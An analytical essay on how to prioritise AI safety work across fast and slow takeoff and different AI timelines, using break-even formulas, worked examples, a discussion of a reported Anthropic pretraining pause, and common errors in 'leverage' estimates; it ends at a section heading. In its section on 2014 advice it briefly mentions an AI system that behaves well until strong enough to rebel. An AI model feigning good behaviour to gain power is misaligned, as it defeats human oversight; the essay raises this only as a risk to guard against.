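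In a slow takeoff, AI companies would do much of the later alignment work themselves, because many alignment problems would first appear in weaker systems and get in the way of ordinary products. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* gives the example of using current AI systems to help people evaluate new ones. Alignment researchers had proposed versions of this idea, but the essay's author came to think that companies would obviously try the simple versions anyway. In a fast takeoff, people who were already worried would do most of the alignment research.

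This supports the first two steps of the 2014 argument but complicates the third. A researcher preparing for slow takeoff can look for the problems that companies will neglect, where there may still be very little work, instead of adding to the large amount of work that companies will do. But this requires predicting what other people will notice and when, whereas a researcher preparing for fast takeoff can just try to solve the technical problem.

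Cotton-Barratt and Ord presented their conclusion as a hedge against fast takeoff, and said a better understanding of the scenarios could strengthen or outweigh it. They applied this conclusion only to direct safety research, and gave different advice about work that might change the speed of takeoff.

### The break-even rule

Both arguments rest on the premise that a fast takeoff leaves little time. Other people then get less work done, which makes each early contribution more valuable, but the short time also makes many contributions useless. The disagreement is over whether the scarcity of effort increases the effect of additional work by more than the lack of time reduces it.

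How large an advantage in tractability fast takeoff needs depends on the other two factors. Scenario A is the better target than scenario B if:

tractability in A / tractability in B > (probability × stakes in B) / (probability × stakes in A)

In the two-scenario example, slow takeoff has a probability of 0.7 and stakes of 60, which multiply to 42. Fast takeoff has a probability of 0.3 and stakes of 100, which multiply to 30. Fast takeoff therefore has to be more than 1.4 times as tractable for effort there to be worth more. Since a unit of effort adds 0.3 percentage points in slow takeoff, it would have to add more than 0.42 percentage points in fast takeoff.

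The logarithmic success curve gives a way to compare the two effects of having little time. On that curve, one more unit of effort adds (k / x) × P(1 − P), where x is total effort, P is the default chance of success and k is the steepness. If k is the same in both scenarios:

tractability in fast / tractability in slow = scarcity × position × usefulness

Here scarcity is the total effort in slow takeoff divided by the total effort in fast takeoff. Position is P(1 − P) in fast takeoff divided by P(1 − P) in slow takeoff. Usefulness is how much a unit of work aimed at fast takeoff contributes in fast takeoff, compared with how much a unit aimed at slow takeoff contributes in slow takeoff.

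The example had 10 units of effort going to fast takeoff and 50 to slow takeoff. If those are the totals, the scarcity factor is 5. The default chances of success, 40% and 80%, give a position factor of 1.5. If work on each scenario were equally useful, fast takeoff would be 7.5 times as tractable as slow takeoff. The example makes it a third as tractable, which assumes that work on fast takeoff is about one twenty-second as useful as work on slow takeoff. Accepting the example's figures therefore means accepting a strong version of the pessimistic argument.

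The table shows how useful work on fast takeoff must be, as a percentage of the usefulness of work on slow takeoff, to deserve priority. It uses the same probabilities and stakes as the example, and the same 80% chance of success in slow takeoff.

| Default chance of success in fast takeoff | If slow takeoff gets 5 times as much work | If slow takeoff gets 100 times as much work |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19% | 0.9% |
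| 10% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 450% | 23% |

If a slow takeoff would attract a hundred times as much work as a fast one, the 2014 argument is hard to defeat. Even if the default chance of success in a fast takeoff were only 1%, the argument would fail only if lack of time made more than three quarters of the work useless. If a slow takeoff would attract only five times as much work, the conclusion depends much more on how hopeless a fast takeoff looks.

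The "hundreds" in the 2014 argument came from comparing the size of a possible mass movement with that of a tiny field. The field has been growing quickly, and more of its work would already be finished if a fast takeoff began tomorrow. If the field has grown tenfold and the expected size of the movement hasn't changed, a ratio of 200 has fallen to 20. The argument for focusing on fast takeoff therefore gets weaker as more people act on it.

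Usefulness is harder to judge. The third step of the pessimistic argument, that today's researchers know too little about the future system, is a problem for slow takeoff too. But in a slow takeoff, others can correct today's mistakes and build on today's ideas. In a fast takeoff, a method has to work more or less as it stands, and the few people in charge have to know about it and choose to use it. A tested monitoring tool already running inside an AI company might lose little of its value, while a theoretical result that still needs five years of engineering would lose nearly all of it.

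A fast takeoff in 2027 would probably start from systems similar to those researchers can already test, whereas one in 2045 could start from a design nobody has thought of yet. The 2014 argument is therefore stronger for an early fast takeoff than for a late one, even though the late one leaves more time to prepare.

### Why experienced researchers and funders should aim at different dates

If timelines are short, fewer people will have worked on AI safety by the time the technology arrives, so each person's work could matter more, but they will have had less time to do it. Forethought compares how far the risk of AI takeover could fall under its 2027, 2035 and 2045 timelines.

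On longer timelines, money can earn returns, researchers can train other researchers, and each discovery can guide the next project. There is also time to found organisations and start very large projects. Takeoff will probably be slower, so there may be an extended period in which people can pay for human-level AI systems to work on safety. A funder could then expand a successful programme much faster than by hiring people, because any number of copies of a system could do the job equally well.

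Shorter timelines probably leave more risk to remove. They also give governments, philanthropists and companies less time to notice the problem and spend money on it, so an extra person is less likely to duplicate their work. On a long timeline, the world may deal with takeover risk adequately without help from the people worried about it now.

People in AI safety may also have unusually high influence over AI projects at present. Many of them work for leading AI companies or collaborate with them, so a company may quickly adopt a new method for reducing risk. Forethought expects that influence to decline if governments take control of AI projects, the field becomes more crowded or the leading projects move to China. It makes this point about improving futures without a takeover, but the point also matters for preventing one, since a safety technique helps only if an AI developer uses it.

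None of this points to the same date for everyone:

| Who is acting, and for what purpose | Timeline on which Forethought expects the most leverage |
|---|---|
| Experienced people who can start work on preventing takeover now | Close to 2027 |
| Funders trying to prevent takeover | Closer to 2035 |
| People trying to improve futures without takeover | 2045 |

An experienced researcher or policymaker can be useful immediately. If little time remains, skilled people will be in shorter supply than money, since new projects need time to grow and new staff need training. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well by the end of 2027, but much easier to spend well by 2035. The recommendation for the third group is more tentative. Forethought can't tell on which timeline people could improve such futures the most. But the improvements matter only if humanity avoids takeover, and Forethought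 considers avoiding it more likely on long timelines.

For the first two groups, the choice between 2027 and 2035 depends on the break-even rule. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that a future without takeover is worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline, so work aimed at 2027 has to remove 30–50% more risk to have the same leverage. Someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point in 2035 should prefer 2027 only if they could lower the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that scenario.

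This threshold leaves out probability. If a planner thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, work aimed at 2027 has to remove 2.6 to 3 times as much risk as work aimed at 2035. If the planner thinks 2027 is twice as likely, it has to remove only about three quarters as much. Forecasts can move that far within a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, three months after the previous forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update Uplift and Revenue* (2026) then shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

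Forethought gives no figures for how much risk anyone could remove on either timeline. It calls it "plausible" that experienced people pass the 30–50% threshold but is less convinced that funders do. Each planner therefore has to apply the threshold to their own opportunities.

Its measure of risk reduction also differs from tractability as defined here. According to the notes to the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, it compares the best use of all of someone's resources with a baseline such as doing nothing. A funder can therefore achieve more on a long timeline just by having more money, even if each dollar does no more good. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which includes many people concerned about AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. If a funder's resources grew at that rate from 2027 to 2035, they would be 2.1 to 6 times as large.

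To make up for this growth and the difference in the value of the future, a dollar spent on the 2027 timeline would have to remove roughly three to nine times as much risk as a dollar spent on the 2035 timeline. A researcher's working hours don't grow like an investment, although the researcher may become more skilled and influential. Experienced researchers have less to gain from waiting than junior ones, which is another reason for the two groups to choose different dates.

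The advantage of working on 2027 also shrinks as that year approaches. When Forethought published its note in January 2026, almost two years remained until the end of 2027. By December 2026 about thirteen months remained, too few for an 18-month project that would have fit in January. A planner who now considers 2027 more likely has to weigh that against how much less they can get done.

### Does work for short timelines carry over to long ones?

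In an essay on broad timelines, Ord warned that people concerned about AI might be neglecting projects that take five or more years to pay off. A commenter replied that most people should focus on short timelines anyway, giving full automation of AI research a chance of perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Independently of those estimates, the commenter expected work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI took longer, and work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI came soon.

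Many technical projects fit this description. A method for identifying an AI system's goals could help in 2027 and still help in 2035, whereas outreach to high-school students would achieve almost nothing by 2027. Forethought partly agrees, pointing out that work on short timelines builds a research community that can move on to other problems if there is more time.

Suppose two projects are equally effective on the timelines they are designed for. The short-timeline project keeps 70% of its effect if AI takes longer than expected, while the long-timeline project keeps only 20% if AI comes early. The short-timeline project is the better choice unless the long timeline's probability times stakes is more than about 2.7 times the short timeline's. If neither project had any effect on the other timeline, the long-timeline project would be better whenever probability times stakes was even slightly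 higher for the long timeline.

The percentages are invented, and the first could be much lower for some work. A technique designed for today's AI systems may be useless if a new design replaces them. A campaign that tells the public to expect superhuman AI in 2027 could do harm if it doesn't arrive, because people may stop listening to the campaigners. If the project does a tenth as much harm on the long timeline as it does good on the short one, it comes out ahead only if the product of probability and stakes is about 1.4 times as large for the short timeline as for the long one. Another reader doubted that short-timeline work does so little harm, since AI companies have used the belief that powerful AI is coming soon to justify building it themselves.

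A simpler argument is that preparation for AI arriving soon has to happen now, whereas preparation for a later arrival can wait until people know they have more time. One forum writer illustrates this with a fixed group of people who expect AI in either ten or twenty years, with equal probability. To give both possibilities equal working hours, the whole group would have to spend the first ten years preparing for the earlier date and, if AI hadn't arrived by then, the next ten preparing for the later one.

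But equal hours are a sensible goal only if an hour of work is worth about the same whenever it is done. Founding a research field or building a movement can take many years, and hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Forethought therefore advises starting some long-timeline work early.

The chance that transformative AI arrives early also doesn't remove most of the value of a slow project. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from first plan to influencing readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so writing a book keeps 80% of the value it would have if he could ignore that possibility. The commenter gives full automation of AI research an even chance within five years, which would leave only about half the value. Ord thinks the best option is often several times better than the next best, so it could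 still be the best after losing half its value.

### When gradual change has high stakes but low tractability

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel, then an AI governance researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, questions the assumption that slow takeoff must be easier to influence because it gives people more time. He thinks that the more gradual AI progress is, the more important instability and "bad attractor states" become compared with alignment failures. An attractor state is a condition that a society tends to move towards and then has trouble leaving, such as a permanent arms race.

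These dangers could have very large stakes even if researchers can do little about them. Garfinkel thinks alignment is probably more tractable, because some amount of technical research, even if very large, would be enough to solve it. Avoiding some bad attractor states might require stable international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, and perhaps no amount of research or insight would be enough to create them.

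He uses the spread of farming in the Neolithic period to explain how such a barrier can arise. Many separate communities had conflicting interests and little ability to coerce one another or make credible promises. Some group was almost bound to adopt any new practice that gave it an advantage, and the others then had to follow or lose influence. Even people who foresaw the results would have had trouble preventing them.

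Garfinkel therefore finds it at least plausible that AI safety and governance researchers should focus on what he calls "brain-in-a-box-ish" scenarios, in which a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any before it, even if such scenarios are relatively unlikely. Under the break-even rule, if gradual change were nine times as likely as a sudden jump and the stakes were equal, research on the jump would need to be more than nine times as tractable to take priority. If research could do nothing about the dangers of gradual change, any real progress on the sudden jump would be enough. Garfinkel is somewhat uncomfortable with this conclusion and thinks people should put more effort into learning how tractable the different risks are.

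The comparison is most persuasive for dangers that only a complete solution would avert. If somewhat stronger institutions would make an arms race somewhat less likely, people could make progress without first building an unprecedented world order. Diplomats or political organisers might also achieve things that researchers can't. Forethought expects slower takeoff to help institutions most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming, such as engineered pandemics. Garfinkel's pessimism is more convincing where one group can gain by ignoring the problem and so force others to ignore it too.

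## When effort changes which scenario happens

Some work on AI risk changes how likely each scenario is. For example, a rule that made AI companies wait before using new models for research might turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. Planners choosing between work on a sudden jump and work on gradual change usually treat the probability of each as fixed. Multiplying those fixed probabilities by stakes and tractability can't capture the value of such a rule.

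### Two ways to raise the value of the future

The expected value of the whole future, V, is the sum of each scenario's probability p times its expected value v:

V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Effort, E, can change both the probabilities and the values. By the product rule of calculus, with Σ meaning a sum over all scenarios:

dV/dE = Σ p × (dv/dE) + Σ v × (dp/dE)

The first sum is the effect within scenarios. If effort changes only the chances of success, dv/dE is stakes times tractability, so this sum adds up the expected impacts from the original formula.

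The second sum is the effect of moving probability between scenarios. Probabilities add up to 1, so one scenario can become more likely only if others become less likely. With two scenarios, the second sum is the probability moved from one to the other, multiplied by the difference between their expected values.

In the example, fast takeoff is worth 40 on average and slow takeoff 88. Moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow gains 0.01 × (88 − 40) = 0.48, which raises the value of the whole future from 73.6 to 74.08. Gaining as much would take nearly four units of effort within slow takeoff, or sixteen within fast takeoff. A unit of effort spent on slowing takeoff would gain more than a unit spent within either scenario if it moved more than about 0.26 percentage points of probability from fast to slow.

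The derivative is accurate only for small changes. A project that moves one point of probability to slow takeoff and also raises the chance of success there by 0.3 points gains 0.48 + 0.126 + 0.0018. The last term arises because the better odds also apply to the futures the project moved. For larger changes, calculating V before and after is safer.

### When a scenario's whole value matters

If work doesn't change how likely a scenario is, only the gap between the scenario's good and bad outcomes affects the value of the work. When work does change that probability, how good both outcomes are also matters. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

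| Version of the example | One unit of effort in fast takeoff | One unit of effort in slow takeoff | One point moved from fast to slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.126 | 0.48 |
| Both outcomes of slow takeoff worth 10 more | 0.03 | 0.126 | 0.58 |
| Both outcomes of slow takeoff worth 50 less | 0.03 | 0.126 | −0.02 |
| Fast takeoff certain to fail, whatever anyone does | 0 | 0.126 | 0.88 |

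In the third row, work within slow takeoff is as valuable as ever, but making slow takeoff more likely is slightly harmful. A planner who knew only the stakes and tractability of each scenario couldn't tell this row from the first.

The forum writer who imagined a group preparing for AI in ten or twenty years makes a conflicting claim, that how good the future would be on a given timeline should affect plans only insofar as it affects how much people can influence that timeline. On this view, if nobody can change what follows a very early arrival of AI, plans should be the same whether the result would be wonderful or terrible.

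The claim holds for the first term but not the second. In the last row of the table, tractability within fast takeoff is zero, so there is no reason to work on making a fast takeoff go well. But avoiding a fast takeoff is worth almost twice as much in that row as in the original example, because a fast takeoff would be hopeless. A scenario at the flat bottom of the success curve may therefore deserve a great deal of work to prevent it, even if trying to make it go well isn't worthwhile.

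Someone could defend the claim by counting the power to prevent a scenario as influence over it, but then the planner has to know the scenario's expected value to work out what that influence is worth. The claim is a good approximation for the projects the writer was mainly concerned with, such as outreach to young people, because they probably have little effect on when AI arrives. If a project gains 0.126 within slow takeoff and also shifts 0.01 of probability towards it, ignoring that shift understates the project's value by only about 4%.

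The difference also affects how to use Taylor and MacAskill's estimates of K, the value of a future without AI takeover. Someone reducing takeover risk on a given timeline needs K, but someone deciding whether to delay AI needs K times the chance of avoiding takeover. Taylor and MacAskill expect both K and that chance to be higher on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, which favours delay. But on Taylor's figures, K is lower on the 2045 timeline than on the 2035 one by a factor of about 1.75. If the chance of avoiding takeover on the 2035 timeline were already above 57%, delaying AI until 2045 would lower the expected value even if it eliminated takeover risk. Those figures are shaky, and they describe worlds where AI happens to arrive in 2045, which may differ from worlds where people delayed it until then.

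### The 2014 advice on slow takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised technical researchers to focus on fast takeoff, but they thought it was a mistake to assume one when choosing strategy, because strategic decisions may change how likely a fast takeoff is. People who can influence the speed should generally push towards a slow takeoff.

They favoured a slow takeoff mainly because it would allow more safety work. They also expected it to leave several groups with advanced AI, because developers would license copies and competitors would have time to catch up. This might keep the balance of power closer to what it is now and make the world less vulnerable to a single AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel, but they weren't sure that having many powerful groups would be better overall.

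Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrated the advice with neuromorphic AI, meaning AI modelled closely on the brain. It would probably be hard to understand and control, so it would be a bad kind to have in a fast takeoff, and some people worried about safety had argued against building it. But an opaque system may also be less able to improve itself quickly, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that people should perhaps prefer it.

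Suppose, with invented numbers, that choosing neuromorphic AI cuts the chance of success in a fast takeoff from 40% to 30%, but cuts the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 20%. The value of the whole future rises from 73.6 to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 88 = 76.4. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would see only the fall from 40% to 30% and reject the idea. But neuromorphic AI, being hard to understand, would presumably cause trouble in a slow takeoff too. If it lowered the chance of success there from 80% to below about 74%, the gain would disappear.

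Technical work can also affect which scenario happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI, as safety researchers often did, might encourage people to build it. In the example, a unit of research on fast takeoff gains 0.03. Publicity about the research would cancel that gain if it moved just 0.06 percentage points of probability from slow takeoff to fast. Researchers who assume a fast takeoff when choosing a technical problem should still ask whether publishing the answer would make a fast takeoff more likely.

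Pushing for a slow takeoff may also produce a worse one than a takeoff that is naturally slow. A takeoff might be slow because AI is hard to improve, or because a rule stops companies from making improvements they already know how to make. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the second situation an overhang. If a company broke the rule or the rule lapsed, progress could quickly catch up to near its original path. Suppose a slow takeoff created by a rule has an even chance of turning into a fast one anyway. The futures that the rule shifts from fast to slow are then worth 64 on average instead of 88, so each percentage point of probability shifted gains 0.24 instead of 0.48. Larsen and colleagues still favour slowing down, because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later burst of progress,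 and because governments might lift the limits gradually or never.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and no incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

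The next day, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Both descriptions can be right. Amodei measured the delay against the distance between competitors, while Lifland measured how much later dangerous AI would arrive. A pause can erase much of a company's lead and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives, if most of what drives progress continues.

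The AI Futures Project's model tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train AI, adjusted for how efficiently the training methods use it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how much effective compute fully automated coding would need. Their preferred method extrapolates how much AI already speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. As AI improves, it also speeds up the research that leads to better AI. Computing power grows on a fixed schedule regardless of AI progress. In the variant that ronbodkin (2026) built in *AI Takeoff*, it grows by about 180% a year.

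Lifland's estimate assumes that research continues while the pretraining run is delayed. Researchers can keep testing ideas and finding better methods, and a run that starts in January can use what they have learned since November. They can also keep improving existing models through post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human researchers. Anthropic mainly loses the help a better model would have given its researchers in the meantime. Losing two or three days is equivalent to research running 5–7% slower for six weeks. Stopping all research for that long would have set Anthropic back by closer to the full six weeks.

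The forecast is much less certain than an estimated delay of two or three days might suggest. ronbodkin's variant puts the arrival of AI that can outperform top experts at nearly everything in June 2027 or February 2029, depending on how quickly AI gets better at judging whether research has real value. But the estimated delay is the difference between the same model's arrival dates with and without the pause, so an error that shifts both dates equally cancels out.

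Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's research staff will arrive in 2027. If that has a 60% chance of happening, spread evenly over the year, a delay of two and a half days would move about 0.4 percentage points of probability from 2027 to 2028. The other measures in the table would move much more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of the compute cap, and Lifland estimated the rest.

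| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pause in one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |
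| 15% cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" |

A 14-day wait does more than a six-week pause because it applies to every new model and repeatedly slows the cycle in which AI improves AI. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring a 60-day one. Even a 60-day wait has a limited effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate on the same group's takeoff model (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a sixth to a third of that.

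### Effects outside the model

Lifland's figure covers only the pause's direct effect on progress, but other companies might also imitate the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. But a rival would probably lose more by delaying a major model than by adopting most practices that recruits ask about. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

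If no other company slows down, Anthropic can delay the first dangerous system by at most its lead over the next developer. If that lead is two months, waiting longer gains no extra time. Anthropic might also lose influence over the other companies, because Amodei thinks the leading company has more of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect a slowdown by all US companies to slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

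Amodei also presents Anthropic's actions as showing support for legislation, and a small effect on the chance of a law could outweigh the direct delay. A law requiring a 60-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, so raising its chance by four percentage points would add about two and a half days of expected delay. For the compute cap, a rise of less than one point would add as much. Nobody has estimated how much the pause changes either chance, and the pause could lower both if legislators decided that companies were already restraining themselves.

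How Anthropic uses the time belongs in the first term, because better security and alignment can improve the odds whenever dangerous AI arrives. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to safety-related projects. Even six weeks of their time would be more than eleven person-years of work. Taking them off their previous projects may also slow progress more than the pause in pretraining does.

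Safety research may greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe even when it doesn't delay AI, according to an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). In the model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. If the company does this early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best policy Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which Gan had to assume.

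## What a single leverage figure hides

A pause in training, a new law and a year of safety research can all raise the expected value of the future. One way to compare them is to give each a single number, which people working on AI risk often call leverage. But two people can quote the same number and mean different things by it. Even if they mean the same thing, the number can hide mistakes that would be easy to spot if they had written down the factors behind it.

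### What people mean by leverage

Forethought uses leverage for the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline occurs.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, use the word more narrowly. They split the progress that one more unit of work makes on a problem into two parts:

marginal progress = average progress × leverage

Average progress per unit of work is a complete solution divided by the total work it would take. Leverage is the progress from the next unit divided by that average. If every unit achieves the same amount, leverage is 1. If people do the easiest work first, leverage starts above 1 and falls as they go on. MacAskill co-wrote both texts, so knowing who is using the word "leverage" doesn't settle what it means.

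Leverage in this narrower sense can be high even when extra work achieves very little. Suppose one problem would take 10,000 units of work to solve, so that the average unit solves 0.01% of it, and the next unit would solve 0.03%. Its leverage is 3. Another problem would take 100 units, and the next unit would solve 1% of it, the same as the average. Its leverage is 1, but the next unit would solve about 33 times as large a share of it as of the first problem.

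Many writers use "leverage" to mean only how much someone can change an outcome, regardless of what the outcome is worth. The multipliers in the career example about the master's degree measured leverage in this sense.

The three meanings give different results in the two-scenario example. The last row of the table assumes that removing all the remaining risk would take 6,000 more units of effort in fast takeoff and 100 in slow takeoff.

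| Meaning of leverage | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected impact if the scenario occurs | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Influence alone (percentage points per unit) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Marginal progress divided by average progress | 10 | 1.5 |

By the last measure, fast takeoff has nearly seven times the leverage of slow takeoff, although a unit of effort does less good there.

An argument about leverage can start with one meaning of the word and end with another. People sometimes argue that short timelines have higher leverage because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of takeover is greater. Both points suggest that one person can remove more risk, which is leverage as influence. The conclusion that work on short timelines does more good also depends on how valuable the outcome is and how likely each timeline is. Suppose someone could remove 20% more risk on the 2027 timeline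 than on the 2035 timeline. On Taylor and MacAskill's estimates, a future without takeover is 30–50% more valuable on the 2035 timeline. Leaving probability aside, this person would do about 8–20% less good by working on the 2027 timeline, despite having more influence there.

The ambiguity can also hide what people disagree about. A commenter on Toby Ord's essay on broad timelines tentatively rejects the claim that work on better futures has higher leverage if timelines are long. Forethought makes that claim mainly because it thinks humanity is more likely to avoid takeover on long timelines. Someone who took leverage to mean influence alone could agree with Forethought about takeover and still reject the claim.

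### Equal figures can respond differently to evidence

Suppose scenario A has stakes of 100, and a unit of effort adds 0.1 percentage points to its chance of success. Scenario B has stakes of 10, and a unit of effort adds 1 percentage point. Leverage is 0.1 in both. The table shows how each scenario's leverage changes if a planner learns something that applies to both.

| What the planner learns | Leverage in A | Leverage in B |
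|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Failure is worth 5 more than expected | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| A unit of effort adds 0.05 points less than expected | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| A new tool lets each unit add another 0.1 points | 0.2 | 0.11 |

A planner who recorded only the two figures of 0.1 couldn't make any of these changes. They would also have trouble knowing which evidence to look for. Experiments with automated safety researchers, for example, can change only the estimate of tractability, while an argument about whether a human dictatorship would be as bad as an AI takeover can change only the estimate of stakes.

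The factors don't always matter in this way. If new evidence halved the stakes in both scenarios, the two figures would still be equal.

The size of the budget matters too, because the two scenarios are equally good for the next unit but not for a large grant. Suppose both have an 80% default chance of success and, within each scenario, every unit adds the same amount to that chance until success is certain. In scenario B, 20 units would make success certain, for a total gain of 2. A funder with 50 units could gain 5 by spending them on scenario A.

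### Counting one advantage twice

Tractability per unit of effort already includes neglectedness, so a planner who adjusts for neglectedness again can reverse a ranking. In the two-scenario example, fast takeoff gets 10 units of effort and slow takeoff gets 50. If a planner multiplies the tractability of fast takeoff by five because it gets a fifth of the effort, its tractability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 points and its expected impact rises from 0.03 to 0.15. Fast takeoff then appears to beat slow takeoff, whose expected impact is 0.126, though neither scenario has changed.

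People who score importance, tractability and neglectedness separately can easily count the same shortage of effort three times. A problem may remain serious because nobody has worked on it, and its most promising solutions may be untried for the same reason.

One way to avoid this is to estimate tractability as if the same number of people worked on each problem, then adjust for scarcity once. If a unit's effect is inversely proportional to the effort already under way, a unit would add only 0.02 points in fast takeoff with 50 units going there. Multiplying by five for scarcity gives the original 0.1.

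In *tlevin's Quick takes*, Trevor Levin suggests dropping neglectedness and multiplying importance by tractability. He thinks people can look directly at existing projects and ask whether they could improve on them, find easy work that others have missed, or make the people already involved more effective. Having many people working on a problem may also be weak evidence that it is important or tractable. Michael Dickens replied that neglectedness is a strong heuristic.

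They can both be right, depending on what a planner knows. A planner who doesn't know what an extra researcher would achieve can reasonably guess that the researcher would achieve more where few people are working. But if the planner has studied the available projects and estimated their effects, those estimates already reflect how many people are working there.

Planners can also count a high chance of catastrophe twice. A high chance may make extra effort more productive, because there are more failures to prevent, but it doesn't raise the stakes. Suppose a planner uses the expected loss in each scenario as its stakes. That loss is 60 in fast takeoff (a 60% chance of losing 100) and 12 in slow takeoff (a 20% chance of losing 60). Multiplying these by the reductions in risk from extra effort, 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, gives 0.06 and 0.036, so fast takeoff seems to have more leverage.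 The correct stakes are the full losses of 100 and 60, which give 0.1 and 0.18, so slow takeoff has more leverage.

The losses of 60 and 12 are the right figures only if the planner measures progress as a share of the remaining problem, as the three-ratio framework does.

### Confusing relative and absolute reductions in risk

A 10% cut in risk can be relative or absolute. A relative cut removes a tenth of the risk, which is 5 percentage points if the risk is 50% and half a point if it is 5%. An absolute cut removes 10 percentage points from any starting risk of at least 10%. Tractability in percentage points is an absolute measure.

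Medical researchers have studied how easily relative figures mislead people. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* points out that a treatment that lowers risk from 10% to 5% and one that lowers it from 2% to 1% both reduce risk by 50%. Both laypeople and health professionals find relative reductions larger and more convincing than absolute ones.

In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, researchers asked family doctors to imagine being a 55-year-old woman deciding whether to take medication. When the medication was described as halving the risk of dying from cardiovascular disease over ten years, 68% said they would take it, but only 18% did when the same effect was described as raising the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%.

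In the takeoff example, relative figures exaggerate the advantage of slow takeoff. A unit of effort removes three times as many percentage points of risk in slow takeoff as in fast takeoff, but nine times as large a share of the scenario's risk. A planner who multiplied these shares by the stakes would give slow takeoff 5.4 times as much leverage as fast takeoff, instead of 1.8 times.

A relative risk reduction is also ambiguous unless we state which risk it reduces. Suppose the 40% chance of success in fast takeoff comes from a 50% chance of avoiding AI takeover and, if humanity avoids it, an 80% chance of avoiding every other disaster. A project that cuts takeover risk by a tenth lowers it from 50% to 45%. The chance of success rises to 0.55 × 0.8 = 44%, a gain of 4 percentage points. The project has removed 10% of takeover risk but only 6.7% of the total risk. Applying the 10% to the total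 risk of 60% would give a gain of 6 points, 1.5 times the true gain.

David Thorstad criticises a similar mistake in research on biological risks. According to the forum post *Summary*, he objects that an influential estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie left out extinction risks from other sources. If biological risk were the only kind, a 1% relative cut would reduce the total risk per century by 1%. But if it is, say, 1 percentage point out of a total of 20, the same cut removes only 0.01 points, or 0.05% of the total.

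A small absolute reduction can also be much harder to achieve than it sounds. Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million lives in expectation, since there could be more than 10^16 future people. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad calls this estimate badly misleading because the reduction it requires is actually very large.

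Some arithmetic supports him. A population of 10^16 amounts to a billion people in each of ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, the risk of extinction would have to be below about two in a million per century. If the risk is now 20% per century and would otherwise stay there, humanity would have to cut every century's risk by a factor of about 100,000. But if later centuries will be extremely safe anyway, a tiny reduction in this century's risk is enough. The same absolute figure can therefore describe a small project or an almost impossible one, depending on the risk in later centuries.

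### Valuing a broad problem but counting only some of the work

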